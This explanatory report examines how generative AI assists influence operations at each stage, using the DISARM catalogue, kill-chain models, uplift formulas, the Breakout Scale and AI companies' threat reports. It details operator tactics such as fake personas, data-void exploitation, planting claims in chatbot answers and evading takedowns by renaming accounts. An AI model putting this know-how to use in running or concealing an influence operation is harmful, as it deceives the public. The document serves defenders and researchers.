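# How much AI helps at each stage of an influence operation, and where defenders can interrupt it

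## What an influence operation is and how it is divided into stages

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it or deceiving them about its nature. Governments, political activists and private firms hired by clients all run such operations. *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union's diplomatic service counted 750 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 53 countries between December 2022 and November 2023. That was nearly double the previous year's figure, but the count covers only incidents that analysts found, so part of the rise may come from more people looking.

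The people running an influence operation have to pick an audience, obtain accounts, write posts, get them in front of people, and start again when a platform removes the accounts. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, affects each of these jobs differently. For example, a model that writes fluent Lithuanian may save a translator's wages, but it doesn't give an account followers. Assessing what AI changes therefore requires dividing the work into stages.

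### Advocacy, advertising and honest error

The DISARM Foundation is a small non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of operators' methods, described below. Its *FAQs* draw on work at Lund University to define an influence operation as a combination of many activities, often by a foreign power, that influence the perceptions, behaviour and decisions of target groups to that power's benefit. This wording alone would cover an ambassador's newspaper column, but the requirement of concealment or deception narrows it.

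Open advocacy is not an influence operation, even though it aims to change minds, because the audience knows who is speaking and can discount the message accordingly. Examples include a charity lobbying under its own name and a foreign ministry posting from its official account. The same applies to advertising that names its real sponsor. But if a foreign government pays local people to place advertisements and hides its own role, those advertisements become part of an influence operation.

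The DISARM Foundation uses "misinformation" for false or misleading material that people share without meaning to deceive, and "disinformation" for material that somebody created or spread in order to deceive. The same post can start as disinformation, when an operator invents a claim, and become misinformation when a worried parent shares it in good faith. The Foundation also uses "disinformation" as an umbrella term for influence operations in general, so even specialists don't always use the word in the same sense.

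An influence operation can spread true information. In 2016 Russian military intelligence hacked and leaked emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, using a front called DCLeaks that it passed off as a WikiLeaks sub-project. The deception was about who published the emails. An operation can also be domestic. In 2021 investigators at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, took down a network in France and Italy that trained people to harass others online over vaccines. Coordination alone is not enough to identify an influence operation. In the 2017 Alabama Senate election, for example, left-wing activists organised their supporters' posts through spreadsheets that anyone could view.

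### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The usual baseline for an operation without generative AI is Russia's Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" (an office of people paid to post under false identities) that targeted American social media users before the 2016 presidential election. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, trace its start to 2013, when it rented office space in Saint Petersburg. US prosecutors alleged in their indictment that it "purchased credit card and bank account numbers from online sellers" and tracked American social media groups by size, posting frequency and audience response, including the average number of comments on a post. In 2015 and 2016 it relied heavily on advertisements.

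So an operation of that period already involved buying what the accounts needed, measuring audiences, writing, and paid promotion, all done by people. The agency later moved some of this work elsewhere. *Tagging FIMI Cases in Elections Using DISARM Framework*, by Fulde-Hardy and François, records that for the 2020 US election it used troll farms in Ghana, Nigeria and Mexico to write and post material for particular American audiences. (FIMI is the European Union's term for foreign information manipulation and interference.) That year the agency also hired real freelance writers for a website called PeaceData, and people in the United States to run advertisements on its behalf.

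An operator without a language model can hire writers abroad or trick real writers into helping. A fair estimate of how much AI helps therefore compares its output with what those writers would have produced.

### Why analysts borrowed the kill chain

A kill chain is a model of an attack as a series of steps. Computer-security teams use it because an intruder has to get through several steps before doing damage, and defenders have a chance to notice the intruder at each one. Nimmo and Hutchins apply the same reasoning to influence operations, arguing that blocking any one step disrupts at least part of an operation and blocking many can stop it altogether.

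They illustrate it with a hypothetical case. Investigators notice that an operation registers its accounts through one obscure email provider, gives them computer-generated faces, and then uses them to spam links to state media. The email provider and the faces come before the visible spam, so a platform that learns to detect that combination may catch the next batch of accounts before they post anything. The investigators then check their records of other cases. If spammers and spies use the same kind of face but the email provider appears in no other case, detecting the faces deserves more of the engineers' time.

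Analysts also needed a shared language. Hacking investigators use "exploitation" to mean running unauthorised code on a victim's machine, but in some models of influence operations it means amplifying a campaign with bots and trolls. The confusion matters in practice because operators mix methods. In 2016 Russian military intelligence used hacking, social media activity, articles placed in real outlets by fake personas, and documents leaked through a third party, so a team that looked only for hacking would have missed most of the activity.

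Part of the appeal of dividing an operation into stages is also the claim that stopping it early is cheaper than repairing the damage later. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) counts this among the points on which the analogy with computer security holds. The paper asserts the claim without measuring it, and whether it is true remains an open question for each stage.

### DISARM

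The most detailed of the staged models is DISARM, an open catalogue of what influence operators do. According to the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Disinformation TTP (Tactics, Techniques and Procedures) Framework* (2022), it arose because media, military and advertising people in 2017 each had their own words for the components of disinformation. SJ Terp began adapting information-security methods to the problem, and in December 2018 a working group of the Credibility Coalition started the catalogue under the name AMITT (Adversarial Misinformation and Influence Tactics and Techniques). The group copied the style of ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that the American research organisation MITRE maintains. MITRE and Florida International University later built a variant of AMITT called SP!CE. In 2022 the teams merged the two into DISARM and set up the Foundation to maintain it.

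The catalogue has three layers. Phases contain tactics, which are the goals an operator pursues at a given point, and tactics contain techniques, which are the concrete actions. The current version, 1.6.1, has four phases, 16 tactics and 391 techniques, of which 288 are narrower sub-techniques, according to Debunk.org's guide *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)*. The definitions in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* give the following picture:

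- Plan has three tactics: Plan Strategy (the end state the operator wants), Plan Objectives (measurable goals on the way there) and Target Audience Analysis.
- Prepare has six. Develop Narratives and Develop Content cover the storylines and the material itself. Establish Assets covers accounts, staff and organisations, and Establish Legitimacy covers whatever makes them look trustworthy. Microtarget fits content to particular audiences. Select Channels and Affordances is the choice of platforms, with an eye to features such as their algorithms and rules.
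- Execute also has six: Conduct Pump Priming (a small release before the main one), Deliver Content, Maximise Exposure, Drive Online Harms (harassing and silencing opponents), Drive Offline Activity, and Persist in the Information Environment, which means staying up despite removals.
- Assess has one tactic, Assess Effectiveness.

The phases are more a checklist than a theory. According to the catalogue's repository, they were created "so we could check we didn't miss anything".

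Analysts tag an incident by attaching codes to the behaviour they observe. For example, T0085 is Develop Text-Based Content, and T0085.001 is Develop AI-Generated Text. Debunk.org, a group that investigates disinformation, advises analysts to first describe what they saw in plain words, with dates and archived links. They then sort each observation by phase, find the tactic that matches its goal, and choose the most specific technique that fits exactly. They keep the evidence next to the code so that a colleague can check it.

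Tagging is most useful when analysts compare cases. Debunk.org tagged a network of X accounts, with names such as @SprinterFamily, that spread pro-Kremlin narratives and changed handles to escape apparent suspensions. It also tagged an operation before Lithuania's 2024 presidential election, in which a persona posing as a journalist from the Russian-language outlet Meduza lured candidates into interviews. The operators used AI to translate the interviews, dubbed them into Lithuanian and put them on YouTube. The two cases used different platforms and formats, but both were tagged with the codes for Distort Facts (T0023) and Geographic Segmentation (T0072.001). An analyst with hundreds of tagged cases can count such overlaps without reading every report. Because the codes are numbers, teams working in different languages can also pool their results, which is how World Health Organization staff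 used the catalogue against anti-vaccination campaigns in Europe.

A code names a behaviour but does not identify the operator, because two unrelated operators can behave alike. Many codes also fit honest people: the catalogue includes formal diplomatic channels and authentic personas, because an operation may use both. Coders also disagree about which code applies. Debunk.org's guide files the Sprinter accounts' posts on X under T0114.001, which is a form of paid advertising in the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Techniques*; posting through accounts that an operator controls is T0115. The list of codes also changes, so counts from different years cannot be compared unless somebody converts them. For example, both of Debunk.org's reports use a code for creating inauthentic accounts, T0090, that no longer exists in version 1.6.1.

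The catalogue of attacks, called the Red Framework, has a companion Blue Framework of 140 countermeasures, sorted by the earliest tactic at which a defender could use each one. The Blue Framework is much weaker and is best read as a list of ideas that still need testing. Volunteers assembled it at a workshop in 2019 from responses they had seen or could imagine, including censorship by authoritarian governments, and the DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework* page advises using it with caution. One entry in the foundation's *Countermeasures*, listed under Plan Strategy as a form of friction, proposes that social media users could pay to keep their personal data private, but its description adds that there are examples of this not working.

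### An invented incident, tagged

Suppose voters in Eastmere, a fictional town, are about to decide whether to sell the municipal water company. A new website called the Eastmere Ledger, which has no newsroom, publishes machine-written articles claiming that the company adds a certain compound to the water. The compound's name hardly appears anywhere else on the web. Twenty accounts with generated portraits and Eastmere biographies post the articles in several residents' groups, and automated accounts repost them. When the platform starts suspending accounts, the remaining ones change their names.

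| What the analyst observed | DISARM technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The stories address voters in one town | T0072.001 Geographic Segmentation | Target Audience Analysis |
| Searches for the compound return little except the Ledger | T0102.003 Exploit Data Voids | Microtarget |
| Software wrote the articles | T0085.001 Develop AI-Generated Text | Develop Content |
| The Ledger poses as a newspaper | T0098.001 Create Inauthentic News Sites | Establish Legitimacy |
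| The accounts have generated portraits | T0145.002 AI-Generated Account Imagery | Establish Assets |
| The account holders claim to be locals and are not | T0097.101 Local Persona, with T0143.002 Fabricated Persona | Establish Legitimacy |
| The Ledger publishes the articles on its own site | T0115 Post Content | Deliver Content |
| The accounts post in several residents' groups | T0119.001 Post across Groups | Maximise Exposure |
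| Automated accounts repost the articles | T0049.003 Bots Amplify via Automated Forwarding and Reposting | Maximise Exposure |
| The surviving accounts change their names | T0128.005 Change Names of Information Assets | Persist in the Information Environment |

The fake residents need two codes because each of the newer DISARM techniques describes only one thing. The DISARM Foundation's *Mapping DISARM RED to Meta's Online Operations Kill Chain* explains why. A platform's staff can often see from technical data that a persona is fabricated, while an outside researcher may see only that the account claims to be a local. With separate codes, the researcher can record the claim without judging whether it is true.

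The table has no code for strategy or for the assessment of results, because the evidence does not show who wanted the sale stopped or whether anyone counted the clicks. DISARM has a planning code (T0081.002) for finding a data void, which is a search term for which little material, or only poor material, exists. But an analyst who can see only that the Ledger filled the void cannot tell whether the operator searched for it or found it by chance. Tagged cases will therefore tend to under-record planning and assessment, and AI's part in them, compared with the stages that leave public traces. The table also does not show how many residents read the articles. Analysts need a separate measure for that, such as the six-category Breakout Scale.

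### The Online Operations Kill Chain and RICHDATA

Nimmo and Hutchins built their Online Operations Kill Chain from the cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle, which include scams and espionage as well as influence operations. It has ten phases, and Russian military intelligence's work in 2016 includes examples of most of them.

The operators first acquired assets (anything an operation controls), in this case email addresses, leased servers, social media accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet. They disguised those assets with stolen profile pictures and invented people, including a supposed writer called Alice Donovan who had matching profiles on several sites. In the third phase, they gathered information on victims and their computer networks. They coordinated and planned the operation through the military chain of command and two numbered cyber units. They then tested defences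 by sending trial versions of their deceptive emails.

The sixth phase, evading detection, covers repeated efforts to stay hidden, whereas a disguise mostly stays the same once chosen. For example, Doppelganger, a later Russian operation that copied the websites of European news outlets, showed its fake pages only to visitors from the countries it targeted.

Two phases deal with reaching people. In indiscriminate engagement, an operator posts material online without trying to reach a particular audience. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion, for example, once posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. In targeted engagement, the operator puts material before specific people through advertisements, relevant hashtags or direct messages. In 2016, the military intelligence officers did this by writing to American reporters. Compromising assets means taking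 over other people's accounts or data. The last phase, enabling longevity, covers how an operation continues after it is exposed. After investigators unmasked the fake persona Alice Donovan, its operators told at least one outlet, in her name, that she had deleted her Facebook account, and they kept posting as her on Twitter.

Most kill chains start with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins put two phases before it because an operator needs a connection, an email address or phone number, and probably an account before studying anybody on social media. They also limit their model to what investigators can observe or show with high confidence, so it leaves out an operation's strategic goal, which DISARM covers in its first tactic, Plan Strategy.

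A more important difference for AI is that none of the kill chain's ten phases covers making content. That makes sense for platform investigators, because accounts and connections are better evidence than prose. But generative AI's most obvious uses are writing, translating and illustrating, and a reader who looked for AI using only this kill chain would find it mainly as a source of fake profile pictures. DISARM is better for studying AI's role because it has a separate tactic for content and codes for generated text, images, audio and video.

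RICHDATA, a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out the stages and techniques human operators use to build a disinformation campaign. *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns* presents it as a "disinformation kill chain" and is the first brief in a series on how advances in AI could help automate that work. The brief usefully describes what people do at each stage before considering what a machine might take over. DISARM and the Online Operations Kill Chain are for investigators working on a specific case, and neither was built to compare human with automated labour. Coarser divisions also exist, such as the four-step pipeline Goldstein and colleagues use to sort countermeasures.

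### Where the chain analogy fails

An influence operation doesn't have to go through every stage of a chain or follow the stages in order. Loth and colleagues use a five-stage chain to sort interventions, but they don't claim that campaigns follow its order. They acknowledge that the stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel, and that an operation can affect people whom nobody profiled beforehand. Nimmo and Hutchins call their links modular because not every operator goes through every phase. Secondary Infektion, for example, posted on a Pakistani forum without first choosing a suitable audience.

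Most influence operations seem to combine several strategies. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues studied 80 campaigns against elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024, which Fulde-Hardy had coded in DISARM. They grouped the techniques into seven strategies, such as releasing a narrative, amplifying it or attacking its critics. Operators combined several strategies in 74 of the 80 campaigns, most often four. The researchers defined the strategies themselves, and the sample contains only campaigns that somebody caught and wrote up, which may favour campaigns that used more strategies.

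Operations can repeat their stages after a takedown, which is their most awkward feature for defenders. After Twitter removed a persona belonging to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, the operators acquired existing accounts, gave them the persona's name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account." After Meta blocked Doppelganger's first fake domains, the operators registered hundreds more. The last phase of one round was the first phase of the next, which Nimmo and Hutchins call a daisy-chain effect. They admit that the boundary between operations is largely arbitrary, and for practical purposes they call an operation new when it has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets.

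An operator can use the removal of its accounts as material for new content. Shortly before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency lost about a hundred Instagram accounts. It responded by falsely claiming that these were a small part of a campaign that had already decided the result. People laughed at the claim, but the response combined the survival, content and distribution stages in one act.

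This weakens one of the claims made for the kill chain. Nimmo and Hutchins write in one place that breaking a link can disrupt part of an operation, and in another that disrupting one tactic can disrupt all of it. Their own cases fit the first claim better. Spamouflage and Doppelganger each lost a link and replaced it, so what a defender gains depends on how quickly and cheaply the operator can do that. Similarly, an AI tool that speeds up one kind of work speeds up the whole operation only if that work was holding up the rest.

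### Seven stages for studying AI

DISARM divides influence operations into sixteen tactics, but the evidence on AI is often not detailed enough to tell them apart. A company that reports misuse of its model can often see that someone asked for posts in Polish, but not which tactic the posts served. Seven broader stages fit that evidence better. Each stage is a kind of work, and an operator may do several in the same afternoon.

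Two of these stages have no DISARM tactic of their own. In conversation with individuals, an operator responds to what a particular person has written, whereas ordinary distribution sends the same material to many people. DISARM splits this stage among its codes for replies, harassment and certain personas. Placement in chatbot answers means getting a claim into what an AI system tells its users, and the nearest DISARM codes concern search engines. DISARM took shape before chatbots were a common source of information. Fulde-Hardy and François included an entry in their codebook for narratives spread through OpenAI and noted that DISARM had no code for it.

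Some tactics belong to more than one stage. Microtarget includes both buying targeted advertisements, which is distribution, and writing in a local dialect, which is content. Drive Online Harms ranges from abusing a single journalist to mass reporting opponents' posts. The table splits these tactics between stages, and its last column gives the closest phases of the Online Operations Kill Chain.

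| Stage | DISARM tactics | Closest kill chain phases |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and audience research | Plan Strategy (TA01), Plan Objectives (TA02), Target Audience Analysis (TA13), Develop Narratives (TA14), Select Channels and Affordances (TA07) | Gathering information; coordinating and planning |
| Setting up accounts and outlets | Establish Assets (TA15), Establish Legitimacy (TA16) | Acquiring assets; disguising assets; compromising assets |
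| Producing content | Develop Content (TA06); localised content from Microtarget (TA05) | None |
| Distribution | Conduct Pump Priming (TA08), Deliver Content (TA09), Maximise Exposure (TA17), Drive Offline Activity (TA10); advertisements from Microtarget (TA05); suppression of opponents from Drive Online Harms (TA18) | Indiscriminate engagement; targeted engagement |
| Conversation with individuals | No separate tactic; replies from Deliver Content (TA09), harassment from Drive Online Harms (TA18) | Targeted engagement, where it uses messages and emails |
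| Placement in chatbot answers | No separate tactic; data voids from Target Audience Analysis (TA13) and Microtarget (TA05), search engine optimisation from Conduct Pump Priming (TA08), keyword squatting from Maximise Exposure (TA17) | None |
| Management, concealment and assessment | Persist in the Information Environment (TA11), Assess Effectiveness (TA12) | Coordinating and planning; testing platform defences; evading detection; enabling longevity |

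## How AI uplift at a single stage is defined and measured

Uplift is what an operator achieves with AI beyond what the same operator would achieve with the best alternative tools and labour, so it depends on who the operator is. The Internet Research Agency already had foreign troll farms writing for American audiences, so a model that writes American English would mainly have saved it wages. The same model would do far more for a lone activist who speaks only Russian and cannot pay a translator.

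The best alternative to one AI model may be another. An operator who loses an account with one company can go to a competitor or download an open-weight model, so AI in general may give a large uplift while any single company's model gives a small one. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but status reports that the user later edited with ChatGPT suggest that the campaign went ahead without its help in planning.

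*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses harmful uplift as the performance of people working with AI divided by the performance of people who have only conventional tools, such as search engines. A ratio of 1 means AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. The paper also recommends testing the AI on its own. In an invented example, people without AI score 20 points, the model alone scores 60, and people using the model also score 60. The uplift is 3, but the people added nothing to the model's own performance.

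Other organisations use "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply the term to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies an improvement, though a tool can have no effect or a negative one. For example, an influence operator may do worse with AI than without it if the machine-written posts all share one telltale phrase.

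### Four kinds of uplift

AI can help an operator do the same work more cheaply, do more of it, do it better, or do something the operator couldn't do before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report from the company that makes the Claude models, instead uses three headings that overlap only roughly with these four: speed, scale and depth. It introduces them in its section on hacking, where it defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it.

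| Kind of uplift | What to compare | Invented example | Anthropic's closest heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Wages and hours for the same output | One editor produces what four used to | Speed, in part |
| Greater volume | Output for the same money | Four editors produce ten times as many articles | Scale |
| Better quality | The response to an equal number of posts | Polish readers no longer notice a foreign writer | Depth, in part |
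| Wholly new capability | Whether the operator could do the task at all | An operator with no Farsi speaker chats in Farsi | Depth, in part |

Lower cost and greater volume often come from the same gain, because an operator whose writers become faster can either dismiss some of them or keep them all and publish more. Speed also matters in itself, since a false story about a power cut is most useful during the outage. Depth fits hacking better than influence operations, because an intruder can get further into a victim's network, but it is less clear what going deeper into an audience would mean.

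Better quality is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on how readers respond. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall in *Cheap Tricks* that their field expected better and more sophisticated operations when generative AI became widely available, but their report's subtitle refers to "AI slop", meaning cheap, low-grade generated material. An operator may reasonably prefer slop if it costs almost nothing to produce and readers scroll past good and bad posts alike.

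When AI provides a wholly new capability, the ratio is infinite because the score without AI is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the closest scrutiny is needed, giving the example of a novice who could not otherwise synthesise a virus. In influence operations, this test would flag too many cases. Someone who speaks no Lithuanian scores zero at writing Lithuanian posts, but could hire a translator for a modest sum. Compared with hiring a translator, AI provides an ordinary saving. The capability is still new for operators who cannot afford a translator or would not trust one with a secret.

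### From one stage to the whole operation

A large uplift at one stage can make little difference to the whole operation. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operation takes 100 hours of work a week, that producing content takes 40 of them, and that AI makes this part ten times faster. The 40 hours shrink to 4, the other 60 stay as they were, and the total falls to 64. The operation as a whole has become about 1.6 times faster. The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is:

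speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the labour that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes it. Even if the model wrote everything instantly, the operation would still need the other 60 hours of work, so the speed-up could not exceed about 1.7. If staff spent ten extra hours a week checking the model's output, the speed-up would drop from 1.6 to about 1.35.

The overall speedup depends much more on p, the share of labour that AI speeds up, than on s, how much faster AI makes that share. If AI sped up 90% of the labour tenfold, the operation would run more than five times faster. This matters because operators use AI for more than producing content. Anthropic found them using Claude to draft employment contracts, build databases of targets and score their own staff's articles. But nobody can yet estimate p reliably. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring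 Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, note that most work on past influence operations consists of separate case studies in no common form, which leaves no baseline for what operations produced before generative AI.

The formula also assumes that staff can move to other work when AI saves them time. If separate teams handle each stage instead, the slowest stage limits the operation's output. For example, if an operator's accounts can publish only 200 posts a day without the platform noticing, using AI to write 2,000 a day leaves 1,800 unused.

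Faster work is not the same as more influence, which calls for a different calculation:

effect = posts × real viewers per post × change per viewer

In another invented case, an operator publishes 1,000 posts, 50 real people see each one, and one viewing in a thousand changes somebody's mind, for a total of 50 changed minds. With AI the operator publishes 10,000 posts, but the accounts have no more followers than before and only five people see each post. The total is still 50, though the operator might be able to show the client a higher post count.

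AI-written text often raises the middle term least. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-generated batch drew tens of thousands of views while others drew almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Lai and colleagues likewise describe the relationship between the amount of content and the size of its audience as complex and nonlinear. The word "real" excludes artificial views, such as those sold by a commercial platform that Anthropic shut down, which let users set how many a target should receive. Artificial views don't change anyone's mind directly, though a high count may impress people or affect a recommendation algorithm.

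This second formula is a simplification because it weights every viewer equally and does not account for how a tenth viewing may have less effect than the first, or more. It works well for posts meant for a large audience, but poorly when an operator wants to win over one official or frighten one journalist into silence.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Company threat reports give the closest view of real operators. Investigators at an AI company can read the requests an operator typed, including requests for plans and staff rules that never appear in public. They may also see an operation while its organisers are still building it, whereas a social media platform usually notices one once the posts are circulating.

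However, AI companies see only what happens on their own services. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses visibility when an operation goes live, and its investigators then depend on public sources and other companies. OpenAI found that operators may use different AI models at different stages, and that the Chinese operation described above also ran models on its own machines. A company could therefore wrongly conclude that AI matters most in the part of the work it can see.

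Case selection also biases the estimates. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were the most notable and novel, and says that they are not typical misuse. This probably makes the average uplift look larger than it is. But the most careful operators may never get caught, and companies do not see those who rely on open-weight models, so the net direction of the error is uncertain.

Figures in these reports often come from the operators themselves, who have reasons to exaggerate to clients and superiors. Anthropic could not verify the millions of views that one operation's dashboard recorded. OpenAI similarly warns that it knew the victims and takings of two scam networks mainly from what the scammers typed. The comparison with output before AI is usually an estimate too. Anthropic writes that staff at Russian state media produced as much as would normally require a whole team of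 trained editors. That is plausible, but it is not a comparison of the same staff's output before and after they adopted Claude.

Experiments can make that comparison, but under artificial conditions. Lai and colleagues reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Only nine claimed to measure an impact. These studies examined whether people could tell AI-generated material from human work, whether they were confident they could, or whether seeing it affected their memory. All nine were one-off studies of limited topics and media. Persuasion experiments are closer to an operator's aims, but they typically show participants the message directly, so they estimate its effect per viewer and don't test how an operator would reach viewers.

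The most direct test of uplift would randomly assign people to carry out an operation's tasks with or without AI. No published trial of influence operations appears to have done this, partly for ethical reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues rule out having participants design real misinformation campaigns and recommend safe substitute tasks. Researchers could, for instance, ask volunteers to win support for a fictional town's recycling scheme on a closed test platform. But the volunteers would not face real account suspensions or an indifferent public, which may be the obstacles that matter most. Counting finished posts could also mislead, because producing them is what a language model does most easily.

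Biosecurity researchers have run such trials, so the method is feasible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2024 OpenAI gave some of 50 experts and 50 students access to GPT-4 as well as the web, and found at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. A computer-based study from 2026 found that newer models made 57 novices about four times as accurate. These results show that it is risky to apply an old finding to a new model, but they don't show how much the models improved, because the tasks and participants also differed.

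Such trials also have practical problems that would recur in studies of influence operations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes them as expensive and slow. It is also getting harder to assemble a comparison group that doesn't use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that ordinary search engines now include AI, and that participants assigned to work without AI can use a commercial chatbot after hours. If they do, the measured uplift will be too low.

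Simulation avoids the ethical problem by replacing the public with software. *IO Factory* (2026) describes a simulated platform where AI-run operators campaign among simulated civilians. The researchers compared how far opinions moved in populations of 10,000 civilians with and without a campaign. This estimates the campaign's effect on a simulated population, but estimating uplift would require a comparison with a campaign run by people without AI. Simulated civilians also may not respond as real ones would.

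The remaining option is to study a real operation before and after it adopts AI. Few studies do this, but Wack and colleagues did so for a propaganda site that began using AI. Such studies have the great advantage of observing a real operator, real output and real readers, but other things change at the same time. An operator may adopt AI in the same month that it hires an editor or a war breaks out, and any increase in readers may be due to the war. To rule this out, researchers need a reliable way to tell which material AI produced and a record of the earlier period. Lai and colleagues count both among the basic requirements for measuring any change that generative AI causes, but researchers studying influence operations usually have neither.

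### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo's 2020 Brookings paper, *The Breakout Scale*, gives investigators a quick way to judge how far a newly found operation has spread, using evidence that outsiders can observe. The scale is based on how many platforms, including traditional media, carry the operation's content and how many communities see it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. The examples below come from Nimmo's later essay in the collection by Jackson and Smith (2022).

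| Category | How far the content has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost only one another |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, which posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums and seldom got a reaction |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela shared its material |
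| 4 | Mainstream media report the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities or leading politicians amplify it | UK opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn unveiling documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| 6 | It has a direct effect on events or policy, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

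In 2020 a call for violence was enough to put an operation in Category Six. The 2022 essay also requires that the threat be specific and that the operators appear willing and able to bring it about.

Nimmo says the scale measures potential impact. An operation fails if nobody sees it, but even one that many people see may not change their opinions. The categories also apply best to single moments. Most Spamouflage videos stayed at Category Two, but the moment when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted one to his 1.7 million followers was a Category Five. The scale is mainly useful for setting priorities. At Category Three, for example, Nimmo suggests that investigators may do best to tell the platforms before the public, because press coverage could push the operation into Category Four.

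Anthropic's September report uses the scale to rate eight of its nine influence cases. One reached Category One, three reached Category Two, three reached Category Three and one reached Category Four. The highest rating went to an operation that broadcast through an existing radio station in the Central African Republic, whose transmitter and established audience gave the operation its reach. The ratings don't measure uplift, since nobody knows which category each operator would have reached without Claude.

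Not all raters apply the categories in the same way. Anthropic put a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it reported no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those accounts. That looks closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definition. Anyone comparing ratings from different organisations should therefore read the reasons given for them.

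*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), raises the more basic objection that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral but misses those that don't. An operator might spend months making a persona into a trusted member of a small online group, or use AI to talk with people one at a time. False information could also be inside an AI model and reach users through its answers. After disrupting an influence-as-a-service network in 2025, Anthropic said researchers needed ways to assess relationship building and community integration. The paper takes up that remark and proposes a framework that covers both, along with information inside models.

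The objection is valid but limited. One of Anthropic's Category Two cases included an AI-assisted impersonation of an activist in live conversations with his contacts, and the number of platforms involved is a poor measure of what those contacts stood to lose. Nimmo's scale would rate such an operation properly only if it later led to a visible event. But the scale's narrowness also makes it usable, because an analyst can apply it to public posts within hours. Measuring trust or private persuasion requires access to private conversations or surveys of the people involved, and outside investigators rarely have either. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several other measures, including an Impact-Risk Index and a Response-Impact Framework, and finds that specialists do not even agree on a name for what they are measuring.

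### Counting AI use by stage

Researchers could learn a good deal about AI's role by recording the stages at which operators ask for its help. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did this for hackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They summarized the actions of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, then matched those actions to ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that inspired DISARM. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics.

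About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware and 84% used it for some form of defence evasion, such as disguising files. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Hackers thus mostly wanted help with preparation. But the balance shifted between the first and second halves of the year, as AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% and AI-assisted searches for user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

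A frequent use of AI is not necessarily an important one. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 that combined the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all accounts. The number of techniques an actor used was a weak guide to risk. One espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. The campaign stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out successive steps largely by itself, a capability for which ATT&CK has no code.

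The selection of accounts limits what can be concluded from the shares. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and about 80% of these had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which may help explain why malware development ranks so high. The counts are also of requests for help, so they don't show how well the hackers would have done without it.

Anthropic's September report presents nine case studies and a list of trends, but no comparable count for influence operations. The DISARM-coded campaigns that Pastor-Galindo and colleagues analysed come closer, but the codes mostly record what operators did and seldom whether AI helped. An AI company could fill part of the gap by coding its banned accounts in DISARM, as Guru and colleagues did with ATT&CK. To measure uplift, researchers would also need to know how long the same tasks take the same kinds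 of operators without AI.

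## Planning a campaign and studying its audience

A campaign usually starts with a client's aim, such as keeping a minister in office or turning a neighbouring country against an alliance. Planners combine that aim with public data about the population and local knowledge, such as which subjects make people angry and which newspapers they trust. They use these to list target groups or named individuals, choose themes for each, and plan who will post what and where.

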